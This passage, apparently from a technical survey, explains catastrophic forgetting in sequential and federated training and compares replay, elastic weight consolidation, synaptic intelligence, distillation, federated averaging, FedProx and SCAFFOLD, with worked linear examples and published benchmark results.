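On CIFAR-10, the balanced method did better with 150 images than the other did with 450, and both were still improving at the largest size. Gains from stored features can level off sooner. In *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (2026), accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 53.1% with 100 stored features per participant, 57.5% with 500, and only 57.8% with 2,000.

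*Forget About It* (2025) reports an experiment that replayed mathematics data while a language model learned law. When mathematics made up 1% of the input tokens, the mathematics score was 2.3 points higher and the law score 0.7 points lower than with a method that uses no replay. At 10%, the mathematics score was 3.5 points higher and the law score 1.7 points lower. Because the legal examples have short answers, even the 1% share of input tokens made up about 11% of the tokens that the model learned to predict. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) describes the same trade-off in image networks, where a very large replay buffer prevents most forgetting but slows learning of the new task.

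Replaying a small amount of earlier data may not be enough to protect a model from harsh later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, a reasoning model trained on repeated solutions dropped 72.9 points after further training on answers alone. Replaying some of the reasoning data reduced the drop to 39.6 points.

### When replay makes forgetting worse

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that replaying one more old example can make forgetting worse, even in a linear model where one set of weights fits every source and the answers contain no errors.

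The construction needs three inputs. Suppose a model has three weights, whose true values are (1, 0, 2), and ten hospitals have already trained it. All ten hold the input (1, 0, 0), whose answer is the first true weight, 1. One of them also holds (1, 1, 1), whose answer is the sum of the true weights, 3. Starting from zero, training at these hospitals brings the weights to (1, 1, 1), which fits both examples. The eleventh and last hospital holds only (0, 0, 1), whose answer is the third true weight, 2.

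Without replay, training on the last hospital's data raises the third weight and leaves the others unchanged, giving (1, 1, 2). The first weight is still right, so the error is zero for nine hospitals. The weights sum to 4 instead of 3, so the tenth has a squared error of 1, and the average over the ten is 0.1.

Suppose the last hospital replays (1, 1, 1), the example the model would otherwise forget. The third weight still has to be 2 and the three weights have to sum to 3, so the first two must add up to 1. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that meets both conditions, lowering each of the first two from 1 to 0.5 and giving (0.5, 0.5, 2). The replayed example is now correct, but the first weight is wrong at all ten hospitals. Each has a squared error of 0.25, so the average rises from 0.1 to 0.25. With more hospitals, the average without replay shrinks toward zero, while with replay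 it stays at 0.25.

Forgetting cannot happen within a single hospital, because training repeats both of its examples until the model gets both right. Replay repeats only some of the examples, and correcting the model's errors on those can cause errors on the ones left out. Replaying (1, 0, 0) alone would not change the weights, since the model makes no error on it. Replaying both examples would lead to the true weights, (1, 0, 2).

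Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also construct pairs of sources for which replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, not only when the choice is unlucky. In the version with three weights, source 1 leaves the weights free to move in one direction, and source 2 leaves them free in two. Source 1's free direction lies only about 7 degrees from the plane of source 2's free directions, so training at source 2 does little damage. A replayed example removes one of source 2's free directions, and the one that remains usually lies farther from source 1's, which brings the angle closer to 45 degrees, where forgetting peaks. Replay makes average forgetting about four times as high, though still a quarter of its peak.

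Replay is safe in this model if there would be no forgetting without it. If the true weights are random, replay is also safe on average when the free directions of the two sources are at least 45 degrees apart. Replay is therefore a concern mainly when the sources closely resemble each other, although the model then forgets little even without replay.

Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found similar behaviour in small neural networks trained on handwritten digits. One network learned upright digits and then the same digits rotated by 45 degrees, with a single upright digit replayed. Replaying a 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%, while replaying a 5 made no clear difference on average and increased forgetting in many runs. Another network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, and any amount of replay helped. When the network instead learned 0 against 6 and then 1 against 7, replaying two examples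 increased forgetting, and replay began to help only at four. The researchers suspect that 0 and 6 look so alike that the boundary between them depends heavily on which examples the buffer holds.

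## Protecting important weights and old outputs

Replay needs earlier data in some form, which many sources cannot supply. *Weight regularisation* avoids this need by adding a penalty to the loss, during training on the next source, for changing weights that mattered for the earlier data. *Distillation* instead penalises changes in the model's outputs, by training the model to match an earlier version of itself.

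### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The best-known penalty is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For the data of two hospitals, $D_A$ and $D_B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(w \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

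The term $\log p(D_B \mid w)$ is minus hospital B's loss, which B can compute. The distribution $p(w \mid D_A)$, called the *posterior*, gives the probability of every setting of the weights given A's data. If A could pass on the whole distribution, B could use it as its *prior*, or starting assumption, and reach the same weights as pooled training without knowing anything else about A's patients.

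No hospital can compute this distribution for a network with millions of weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore approximate it with a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on the weights $w_A$ that A finished with. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so B minimises its own loss plus a quadratic penalty:

$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(w-w_A)^\top F\,(w-w_A)$$

The *Fisher information matrix* $F$ measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities on A's data respond to small changes in the weights. Near a minimum, it approximates the second derivative of A's loss, so it describes how steeply that loss rises in each direction around $w_A$. Huszár notes in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) that the derivation fixes $\lambda$ at the number of examples in A, but EWC treats it as a tunable setting.

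The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number $F_i$ per weight, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_{A,i})^2$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare this to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

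### The penalty in the linear example

In the two-source example with inputs 45 degrees apart, source 1 has the input (1, 0), and training on it leaves the weights at (1, 0). Squared error is a negative log-probability if each answer is the model's output plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/2. For a single input $x$, the Fisher matrix is then $2xx^\top$, so its diagonal entries are $F_1=2$ and $F_2=0$. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is $(w_1-1)^2$, which is exactly source 1's loss.

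Training on source 2 now minimises source 2's loss plus this penalty. Both are zero at (1, 1), so training ends there for any positive $\lambda$, even though it never uses source 1's example. Without the penalty, training ended at (1.5, 0.5). The penalty matches source 1's loss exactly because that loss is quadratic. In a deep network, the match holds only close to $w_A$.

A penalty that protects both weights equally does much worse. With $(w_1-1)^2 + w_2^2$, training at source 2 ends at (1.25, 0.25), which is wrong for both sources. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a network to read handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With no penalty the network forgot the first task, and with a uniform penalty it could not learn the second properly. With EWC it learned the second task and still remembered the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues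 (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as Kirkpatrick's, and again found that the network forgot much less with EWC but learned new tasks slightly less well.

In a harder test, a network learned ten Atari games on a schedule that returned to each game several times, much as a cyclic hand-off returns to each source. With plain training, its total score stayed below 1 on a scale where 10 means human level at every game. With EWC, it learned to play several games, though it also had a small set of weights reserved for each game and replayed recent experience.

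### When importance is not a property of single weights

The diagonal was enough in the example because source 1's input uses only one weight. Suppose instead that the model trains first on the source with the input $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the answer $\sqrt2$, which takes the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The other source still has the input (1, 0), but its answer is now 2, so only the weights (2, 0) fit both sources. Plain training on this second source ends at (2, 1).

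Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the earlier source. All four entries of its Fisher matrix are 1, so the full penalty is $\tfrac12(\delta_1+\delta_2)^2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the changes in the two weights. The penalty is zero whenever one weight falls by as much as the other rises, so training reaches (2, 0).

The diagonal penalty, $\tfrac12(\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2)$, discourages any change to the second weight. The new source's data give no reason to change it either, so it stays at 1. With $\lambda=1$ the weights end at (1.67, 1), with an error of 0.47 on the earlier source and 0.33 on the new one. Changing $\lambda$ lowers the error on one source only by raising it on the other.

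The diagonal can miss almost all of the Fisher matrix in a real network too. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator small enough to compute the whole matrix. The relative error of the diagonal was close to 1.0 at every noise level checked, about what a matrix of zeros would give. Gradients from different examples mostly pointed the same way, so a penalty along that one direction captured most of the matrix when the images were very noisy, and it took no more computation than the diagonal. Together with generated replay, this penalty more than halved forgetting on a long sequence of ImageNet classes. The paper's explanation for the shared direction depends on how image generators treat very noisy inputs, so gradients in classifiers may not line up in the same way.

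### Measuring importance

The Fisher information averages over the answers that the model itself would give. Many implementations of EWC instead use only the correct answer for each example, a shortcut known as the *empirical Fisher*. In the linear example, this shortcut removes the protection completely. At (1, 0) the model fits source 1's example perfectly, so the gradient is zero and every weight gets zero importance.

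Classifiers have a milder form of this problem, because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and a weight's importance depends on the square of the gradient. If the representations are similar, a patient the model diagnoses correctly with probability 0.99 therefore counts 1/1,600 as much as one with probability 0.60. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that this leaves weights unprotected because the model has learned to use them confidently, so they reverse the sign of the scores when computing importance. They also criticise *Memory Aware Synapses* (MAS), which measures how much each weight affects the size of the outputs. MAS avoids the vanishing gradients but protects weights behind strongly negative scores, which hardly affect the answer.

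Examples that the model fits badly have the opposite effect. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) trained a small two-class network after flipping 5% of the labels. The mislabelled examples contributed 78% of the total importance, but 5% after Wiest divided out the size of each example's output gradient. In a comparison with settings fixed before testing, this correction raised accuracy by 2.0 points on a sequence of image-classification tasks but made no clear difference on language tasks. In a separate set of runs, Wiest tested Liu and Chang's sign reversal. It scored 56.9% on image classification, against 59.8% for ordinary EWC, but raised the score on an image segmentation sequence from 0.09 to 0.31.

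van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the importance on CIFAR-10, with five tasks of two classes and a separate output layer for each. Average accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact one. Computing the exact values on only 500 examples gave 84.6% and added about 7% to the training time. The best penalty strength differed by orders of magnitude between the methods, so a value copied from another paper may be useless.

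*Synaptic Intelligence* (SI) gathers importance during training instead of afterwards. At every step, each weight gets credit for the part of the fall in loss that its own movement explains. At the end, the source divides the credit by the square of the weight's total movement:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\sum \Delta w_i\,\big(-\partial L/\partial w_i\big)}{(\text{total change in } w_i)^2+\xi}$$

The sum runs over all training steps, $\Delta w_i$ is the change in weight $i$ at each step, and the small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. When the model trains on source 1 in the linear example, the loss falls from 1 to 0 while the first weight moves from 0 to 1. With small steps, the first weight's importance is therefore about 1 and the second's is 0, and the penalty again equals source 1's loss. Because importance accumulates during training, it remains after the model fits source 1 perfectly.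 But SI also assigns one number to each weight, so it fails in the same way as the diagonal Fisher when a source depends on a combination of weights.

*Fishers for Free?* (2025) estimated weight importance with even less computation, using the record of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep. This worked slightly better than the Fisher in three test sequences. The task was known at each step in all three, because earlier work had found that EWC performs poorly when the set of classes changes or when the domain changes, as it usually does when a model moves to another hospital.

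### An importance matrix that travels with the model

With more than two sources, EWC can keep a separate penalty for each one, anchored at the weights reached after training on it. Huszár shows that this counts the early sources more than once, because B's final weights already reflect the penalty for A. The consistent version uses a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, with importance values summed over all earlier sources. Its storage does not grow with the number of sources. When the model returns to a source, that source's share should be removed from the sum, since the model can now train on the real data again. But this requires storing each source's share separately.

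*Cyclical Weight Consolidation* (Song, Wang and Wang, 2024) adapts the idea to the cyclic hand-off and handles returns more simply. Each source passes on the model with a *consolidation matrix* $C$, which holds one number per weight and starts at zero.

1. A site receives the weights $w^{\text{prev}}$ and the matrix $C$ from the previous site. It trains on its own loss plus the penalty $\sigma\sum_i C_i\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{prev}})^2$, where $\sigma$ sets the strength.
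2. It estimates the importance $E_i$ of each weight for its own data, using SI or the Fisher information, and adds $E_i$ to $C_i$.
3. It sends the new weights and the new matrix to the next site.
4. At the start of each new round, the collaboration multiplies the whole matrix by a decay rate $\gamma$ below 1.

Without the decay, the matrix would keep growing and the weights would hardly move. If every round added the same amount, the matrix at the start of a round would hold $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ rounds' worth of importance. Song and colleagues used a decay rate of 0.5 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which gives one round's worth, and 0.9 for CIFAR-10, which gives nine. A returning site therefore trains under a penalty that still includes some of the importance it added earlier.

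Song and colleagues tested the method with four simulated sites, one epoch per visit and SI to estimate the importance of each weight. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a test set drawn from all the sites. For the skin images, accuracy is averaged over seven diagnoses.

| Data | $\alpha$ | Plain cyclic hand-off | Federated averaging | Cyclic with consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 85.5 | 93.6 | 98.0 |
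| MNIST | 0.1 | 94.6 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 24.9 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 28.4 | 46.1 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Skin images | 0.1 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 45.7 |
| Skin images | 1.0 | 48.5 | 43.1 | 56.4 |

Each figure is the best score over all the rounds (100 rounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 150 for the skin images). Real hospitals could not pick the best version this way because they have no shared test set. Song and colleagues also tested the hand-off models after every site but the averaged model only once per round, so the hand-off models had more chances of a lucky score. Plain hand-off probably gains most from reporting the best score, because its accuracy swings most. At a typical point in training, consolidation's lead over plain hand-off is therefore likely to be larger than in the table, and its lead over averaging smaller.

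Consolidation also makes long visits useful. On MNIST at $\alpha=0.01$, the plain hand-off took 37 rounds to reach 75% accuracy with one epoch per visit and 39 with eight. With consolidation, the model took 6 rounds with one epoch per visit and 3 with eight.

Comparisons by other groups are much less favourable to importance penalties. In *SFedKD*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split image collections among 100 sources and trained the model on ten randomly chosen sources in each round. With two classes per source on CIFAR-10, the plain hand-off reached 54.7% and consolidation 55.2%. On a set of skin images, consolidation was four points worse. They suggest that the importance values of different sources conflict and keep the model from learning from new ones.

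Huang and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with single-pass and cyclic hand-offs among four or five centres. They ran each method 30 times, and neither EWC nor SI did significantly better than a plain hand-off on any of their three data sets. In a single pass with noisy images at the last centre, accuracy fell steadily from 48.0% to 44.7% as they raised SI's penalty strength from 0.1 to 100. Holding the unimportant weights in place and freeing the important ones did not help either.

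The disagreement may come from how the sources differ. In the digit experiments of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, two similar tasks depended on much the same weights throughout the network, while less similar tasks used separate weights in the early layers. A model that makes the same diagnosis from different hospitals' scanners is likely to rely on the same weights for each hospital. Training on a new hospital's data has to adjust those weights, but the penalty holds them in place.

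### Distilling from the model that arrived

Distillation puts no penalty on the weights. In *learning without forgetting*, the simplest version, a source keeps a frozen copy of the model it received. It runs its own training examples through the copy, called the *teacher*, and trains the new model, the *student*, on

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,D\big(f_{\text{old}}(x),\, f_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

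where $D$ measures the difference between the two models' outputs on the same input $x$. The source needs neither old data nor any extra transfer.

In the linear example, this works less well than EWC. The copy has weights (1, 0) and outputs 0.71 on source 2's input, where the correct answer is 1.41. With $\lambda=1$ and squared differences, the student's output settles halfway between the two, at 1.06. Its weights end at (1.25, 0.25), the same as with a uniform penalty. Because the only inputs available are from source 2, matching the copy on them amounts to stopping training early.

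A classifier benefits more, because the teacher also supplies probabilities for classes that the new source lacks. In the earlier example of a centre with only Parkinson's patients, the incoming model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.12 on a patient's scan. Plain training keeps pushing this towards zero, which eventually ruins the model's answers for healthy people. Distillation at $\lambda=1$ stops the decline at 0.06, halfway between the teacher's 0.12 and zero. At that point the model still gives "healthy" a probability of 0.83 on a healthy person's scan, down from 0.88 on arrival.

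Huang and colleagues found that distillation helped where the importance penalties did not. The table shows their cyclic results for centres with different data. The photographs are divided among five centres, with noise added at the last. The retinal images come from five groups with different image formats, and the brain scans come from four groups with different origins or scan types.

| Data | Pooled | Plain cyclic | EWC | SI | Distillation |
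|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (% correct) | 55.6 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 49.5 | 54.7 |
| Retinal images (% correct) | 79.7 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 |
| Brain tumours (Dice) | 0.738 | 0.671 | 0.666 | 0.671 | 0.735 |

All three gains from distillation are statistically significant, and on the tumours distillation nearly matched pooled training. It made no difference when all the centres had the same kind of photographs. When the noisy centre came third instead of fifth, the gain shrank to about a point and was no longer significant. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend placing unusual centres at the end, the opposite of the advice for a plain hand-off, where the last source has the most influence. Their recommendation makes sense only if the teacher is good enough to limit that influence. In a single pass over the retinal images, distillation raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.1% when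 the first centre's model was a good one. With a random first model, the gain was about four points and not significant.

### Several teachers

A model that has just been trained on one source is a poor teacher for classes missing from that source. SFedKD therefore uses several teachers, which are copies of the model taken after it trained on different sources in the previous round. A server chooses them by the mix of classes at each source. It starts with the source whose mix is closest to equal shares of all classes, then repeatedly adds the one that brings the combined mix closest to equal shares. Xu and colleagues used five teachers from the ten sources in each round.

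The method splits a teacher's output into two parts and weights the teachers separately for each. The first part is the probability the teacher gives the correct class versus all the other classes combined. Here, teachers from sources with a class mix similar to the current source's count more, because they have learned the current classes best. The second part is how the teacher divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. Here, teachers from dissimilar sources count more, because they have learned classes that can't be learned from the current source.

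Suppose there are three classes and the current source has only the first. Teacher P comes from a source with class shares (0.8, 0.2, 0) and teacher Q from one with (0, 0.2, 0.8). Adding up the absolute differences from the current source's shares gives a distance of 0.4 for P and 2.0 for Q. P then gets 83% of the weight on the correct class, and Q gets 83% of the weight on the wrong ones.

The table compares SFedKD with the other hand-off methods, using 100 sources. Each source had two classes, or 20 for CIFAR-100. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

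| Data | Plain hand-off | With consolidation | SFedKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photographs | 81.8 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.0 | 32.3 | 40.2 |
| Skin lesions | 62.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 |

The lead on the skin lesions is within the noise, since the plain hand-off varied by more than five points between runs. Most of the gain comes from having several teachers. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the plain hand-off reached 50.6%, five equally weighted teachers 60.4%, and the full weighting scheme 64.3%. Choosing the teachers by their class mix instead of at random added about three points on the most uneven split with five teachers, and about one on more even ones.

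### What protection costs

An importance matrix has as many numbers as the model has weights, so sending it doubles the traffic, to 260 GB per hand-off for a 130 GB language model. With SFedKD, each source needs five teachers as well as the current model and must run its training examples through all of them.

The penalty strength is hard to set in a hand-off because no source can measure forgetting at the others. Choosing it well takes several complete training runs, with every source reporting its scores. When Song and colleagues tested different strengths on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.1$, accuracy still swung widely at a strength of 1, and a strength of 10 gave the best result. At 100, the swings disappeared, but the model settled at a lower accuracy.

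*Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* reports an experiment in which 12 air-quality stations in Beijing trained a model by federated averaging on eleven seasons in turn. The best strength for EWC was $10^6$, $10^8$ or $10^{10}$, depending on which of three quantities measured at the stations was forecast. SI needed strengths between 3 and 14.

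The same benchmark shows that protection can hinder new learning. The table gives scaled errors for temperature, where lower is better.

| Method | Forgetting | Error just after learning a season | Final error over all seasons | Computing time (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.32 | 43.3 | 44.9 | 1.00 |
| EWC, fixed anchor | 0.05 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 1.18 |
| EWC, updated each season | 0.07 | 44.2 | 44.5 | 1.25 |
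| SI | 0.01 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 1.20 |
| Distillation | −0.06 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 1.17 |
| Replay | −0.63 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 1.52 |

EWC with a fixed anchor almost eliminated forgetting, but the model ended up worse than with no protection because its weights were tied to the starting model for all eleven seasons. Moving the anchor after each season fixed most of this problem. For the other two quantities, wind speed and fine-particle pollution, every method did better than no protection. Replay was the most accurate throughout, but it can be used only where stations may keep old records. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) points out that the benchmark defined the boundaries between tasks in advance, and a deployed forecasting system could not rely on that. In a hand-off, the boundary is always clear because each source knows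 when the model arrives.

The importance matrix is also a second set of statistics about the data. In the first round, the second site receives values computed only from the first site's patients. Later sites receive sums, which are harder to separate into each site's contribution. But Wiest's experiment with flipped labels suggests that even a large hospital's matrix may mostly reflect the few patients whom the model fits worst, who are often the unusual ones. SFedKD sends no such matrix, but its server has to know the share of each class in each source's data, which for a hospital is its mix of diagnoses.

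Huang and colleagues consider it extremely hard to reconstruct patients' images when one centre hands a model to the next, because the centres share no intermediate features and attacks on detailed images need accurate batch-normalisation statistics. But with many image networks, the centres send those statistics along with the weights.

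## Training in parallel and averaging the results

Importance penalties and distillation restrict training on whichever source comes last. Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains on all sources in parallel, so no source comes last. In each round, every source $m$ trains its own copy of the shared weights $w$ and returns it as $w_m$. The server then replaces $w$ with the average $\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,w_m$, where $n_m$ is the number of examples at source $m$ and $n$ is the total.

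All the copies start from the same weights, so a source's influence depends on its share of the examples and on how far it moves its copy, not on the order of the sources.

If each source takes a single step on all of its data, a round is exactly one step of gradient descent on the pooled data, because the average of the sources' gradients is the gradient of their joint loss. Sources take more steps per round to reduce the number of transfers. From the second step on, each source computes its gradient at its own weights, so the round no longer exactly matches pooled training.

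In the linear example with inputs 45 degrees apart, both sources start at (0, 0). Source 1 trains its copy to (1, 0) and source 2 trains its copy to (1, 1), so the average is (1, 0.5). That is 0.5 from the true weights of (1, 1), while a hand-off ends its first round 0.71 away. In the second round, source 1's copy already fits its data and doesn't change, source 2's moves to (1.25, 0.75), and the average is (1.125, 0.625). Averaging is then 0.40 away and the hand-off is 0.35 away. After ten rounds, averaging is 0.11 away and the hand-off is 0.001 away. Averaging falls behind because it halves any correction that only source 2 can make. Its rounds are shorter, since both sources train at once, but even twenty of them leave the model 0.02 away.

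When the sources conflict, averaging does better than a cyclic hand-off. For example, the losses $\tfrac12x^2+x$ and $\tfrac12x^2-x$ have their joint optimum at 0, but a cyclic hand-off with complete training ends every round at 1. With averaging, one copy moves toward −1 and the other toward 1 by the same rule, so the two pulls cancel. If local training leaves a fraction $c$ of the distance to each local optimum, each round takes the averaged weight from $x$ to $cx$. The averaged weight therefore approaches 0 however long the sources train, and reaches it in one round if they train to completion.

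### Each copy still forgets

Averaging happens only at the end of a round. Until then, each copy trains on one source's data and forgets the others, just as a model does after a hand-off. Legate and colleagues measured this by testing each copy on the other participants' images before and after local training. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 sources at $\alpha=0.1$. Ten sources took part in each round, and each copy trained for three epochs, about 21 steps.

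At the end of local training in round 1,200, one source's copy of the model scored 94% on that source's images and 0% on the images of seven of the other nine sources. The shared model had scored 98% on one of those seven at the start of the round. Averaged over the ten copies, local training lowered accuracy on the other sources' images by about 41 percentage points. Each source had only 50 test images, so the individual figures are rough, but the overall drop is clear. The averaged model's accuracy also fell sharply when sources took many more than 21 steps per round.

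Much of this damage comes from absent classes, whose scores ordinary cross-entropy pushes down on every example. Legate and colleagues change the second term of the loss:

$$L = -z_y + \log\sum_k \beta_k\,e^{z_k}$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the source's own data. A class that the source lacks has $\beta_k=0$ and drops out, so training no longer pushes its score down. With this loss, local training in the same round lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average. At each method's best learning rate, final accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.0% to 58.1% on CIFAR-100. The loss made no clear difference on a collection of handwritten characters.

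This loss does not depend on averaging, so a source in a hand-off could use it too, though Legate and colleagues tested it only in parallel training. At a source with a single class, $\beta_y$ is 1 and every other share is 0, so the loss is zero whatever the model predicts. Training at a centre with only Parkinson's patients would therefore leave the model unchanged.

### Drift that does not cancel

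*Client drift* is the movement of a source's copy toward that source's own optimum and away from the optimum for all sources. In the example with the losses $\tfrac12x^2\pm x$, the drifts cancel because both losses curve equally. Li and Lyu (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, include a pair without that symmetry:

$$L_1(x)=x^2+x,\qquad L_2(x)=-x$$

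The average loss is again $\tfrac12x^2$, with its optimum at 0. Suppose the model starts there and each source trains its own copy for ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The two gradients start out equal and opposite. But source 1's gradient, $2x+1$, shrinks as its copy approaches −0.5, so the copy ends near −0.45. Source 2's gradient is −1 everywhere, so its copy reaches 1. Averaging the two copies gives about 0.28, so one round of training has moved the model away from the optimum.

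With further rounds, averaging settles at 0.62. Handing the model from source 1 to source 2 also settles at 0.62 when measured after source 2, but at −0.38 when measured after source 1. The hand-off settles in fewer rounds because each round leaves 11% of the distance to the final value, compared with 55% under averaging.

Li and Lyu's sequential scheme draws a new random order every round, which helps on this pair. The table gives the distance from the joint optimum after many rounds of ten local steps, using the root-mean-square distance for the random order.

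| Learning rate | Averaging | Hand-off, fixed order | Hand-off, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.016 |

A small learning rate nearly removes the error in all three schemes but slows them down. At a learning rate of 0.01, each round leaves 91% of the remaining distance under averaging and 82% under the hand-off. In Li and Lyu's simulations of this pair, the hand-off was also faster and ended closer to the optimum.

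### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

Two well-known corrections try to limit drift without shortening local training. *FedProx* adds a penalty to each source's loss for moving away from the weights it received at the start of the round:

$$L_m(w_m)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w_m-w\rVert^2$$

FedProx's penalty is the uniform spring that performed poorly against elastic weight consolidation, except that its anchor moves every round. In the example just given, source 2's copy would never finish training without the penalty, since $-x$ has no minimum. The penalty lets both copies finish, and the averaged weight settles at $1/\mu$. For $\mu=10$ the remaining error is 0.1, but each round closes only a twelfth of the distance to $1/\mu$. Like a smaller learning rate, a larger $\mu$ reduces the error but slows training.

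*SCAFFOLD* estimates the drift and subtracts it. Each source keeps a record $c_m$ of its average gradient during its last round, and the server keeps the mean of the records, $c$. A local step is then

$$w_m\leftarrow w_m-\eta\,\big(\nabla L_m(w_m)-c_m+c\big)$$

At the joint optimum in the example, source 1's gradient is 1, source 2's is −1 and the mean is 0. Once the records hold these values, both corrected gradients are 0 at that point, so neither copy moves. With ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the model now approaches 0 instead of 0.62, and its distance from 0 roughly halves each round. Sending the records along with the weights doubles the traffic. A source that takes part only occasionally also corrects its gradients with an old record.

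The gains are uneven. With 30 sources, Legate and colleagues measured 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for plain averaging, 79.4% for SCAFFOLD and 77.6% for FedProx, differences no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 49.4%, 53.2% and 48.7%, respectively. Plain averaging with their modified loss reached 86.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.0% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that corrections like SCAFFOLD and FedProx may restrict too much what a source can learn in a round.

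### Better per round, slower per hour

The theory favours the hand-off when the number of rounds is the limit. For strongly convex losses (those that curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), Li and Lyu compare bounds on the excess loss after $R$ rounds with $M$ sources. With the same constants for curvature, the part due to differences between sources is proportional to

$$\frac{\zeta^2}{R^2}\ \text{ in parallel}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\zeta^2}{MR^2}\ \text{ in sequence}$$

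where $\zeta^2$ measures how much the sources conflict, as in the bound for cyclic training. With ten hospitals, the sequential bound on this part is a tenth of the parallel one.

The factor of $M$ comes from how far the model has to move on each source. In parallel, the average cannot move farther than the copies do, so each copy has to cover the whole distance the model should move in a round. In sequence the moves add up, so each source needs to cover only $1/M$ of that distance, which also cuts its drift to $1/M$. When the order is random, the drifts of successive sources partly cancel, so over a round they add up to about $\sqrt M$ times one source's drift, not $M$ times. The accumulated drift is therefore about $\sqrt M/M$ of the parallel drift, and its square is about $1/M$ of the parallel drift squared. This also explains Li and Lyu's finding that the best learning rate is smaller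 in sequence than in parallel, and smaller still when the sources differ more.

These are only upper bounds, so a method may do much better than its bound. On the symmetric pair, averaging is exact but the hand-off is not, regardless of the bounds. Li and Lyu attribute this mismatch to existing theory of the parallel scheme, which largely ignores what averaging cancels. In their journal paper, they find that under a stricter measure of heterogeneity, the sequential advantage can disappear when the sources are very similar.

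The two schemes' rounds also take different amounts of time. If every source trains equally fast and transfers are quick, a sequential round takes as long as $M$ parallel ones. In the time of $R$ sequential rounds, the parallel scheme runs $MR$ rounds, and its bound on this part becomes $\zeta^2/(M^2R^2)$, which is $M$ times lower than the sequential one. Li and Lyu compare by rounds because both schemes then do the same total amount of computation. That comparison is right when sources pay for electricity or traffic, but not when they are waiting for a model.

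To test the theory on images, Li and Lyu split CIFAR-10 among 500 sources and CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same number of classes, among 1,000. Each source held images from one or two classes. Ten randomly chosen sources took part in each of 4,000 rounds, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each scheme. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with 20 local steps.

| Images and network | One class each: averaging | One class each: hand-off | Two classes each: averaging | Two classes each: hand-off |
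|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 62.0 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
| CINIC-10, VGG-9 | 46.0 | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.8 |

When each source held one class, handing the model from source to source beat averaging in every comparison, by 32 points in one case. With two classes per source, its lead on CIFAR-10 was small (within the variation between runs for the ResNet), and averaging did about as well or slightly better with 50 local steps.

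These results look like the reverse of the hospital studies, where averaging was steadier and usually better. Much of the contrast is probably due to differences between the sources' data. The brain-tumour hospitals all had the same task and the same kind of scan, so their copies of the model mostly agreed, and averaging kept what they had in common. A copy trained on a single class learns to give that one answer for every input. Ten random sources with one class each cover only six or seven of the ten classes on average, so the averaged model also misses some classes.

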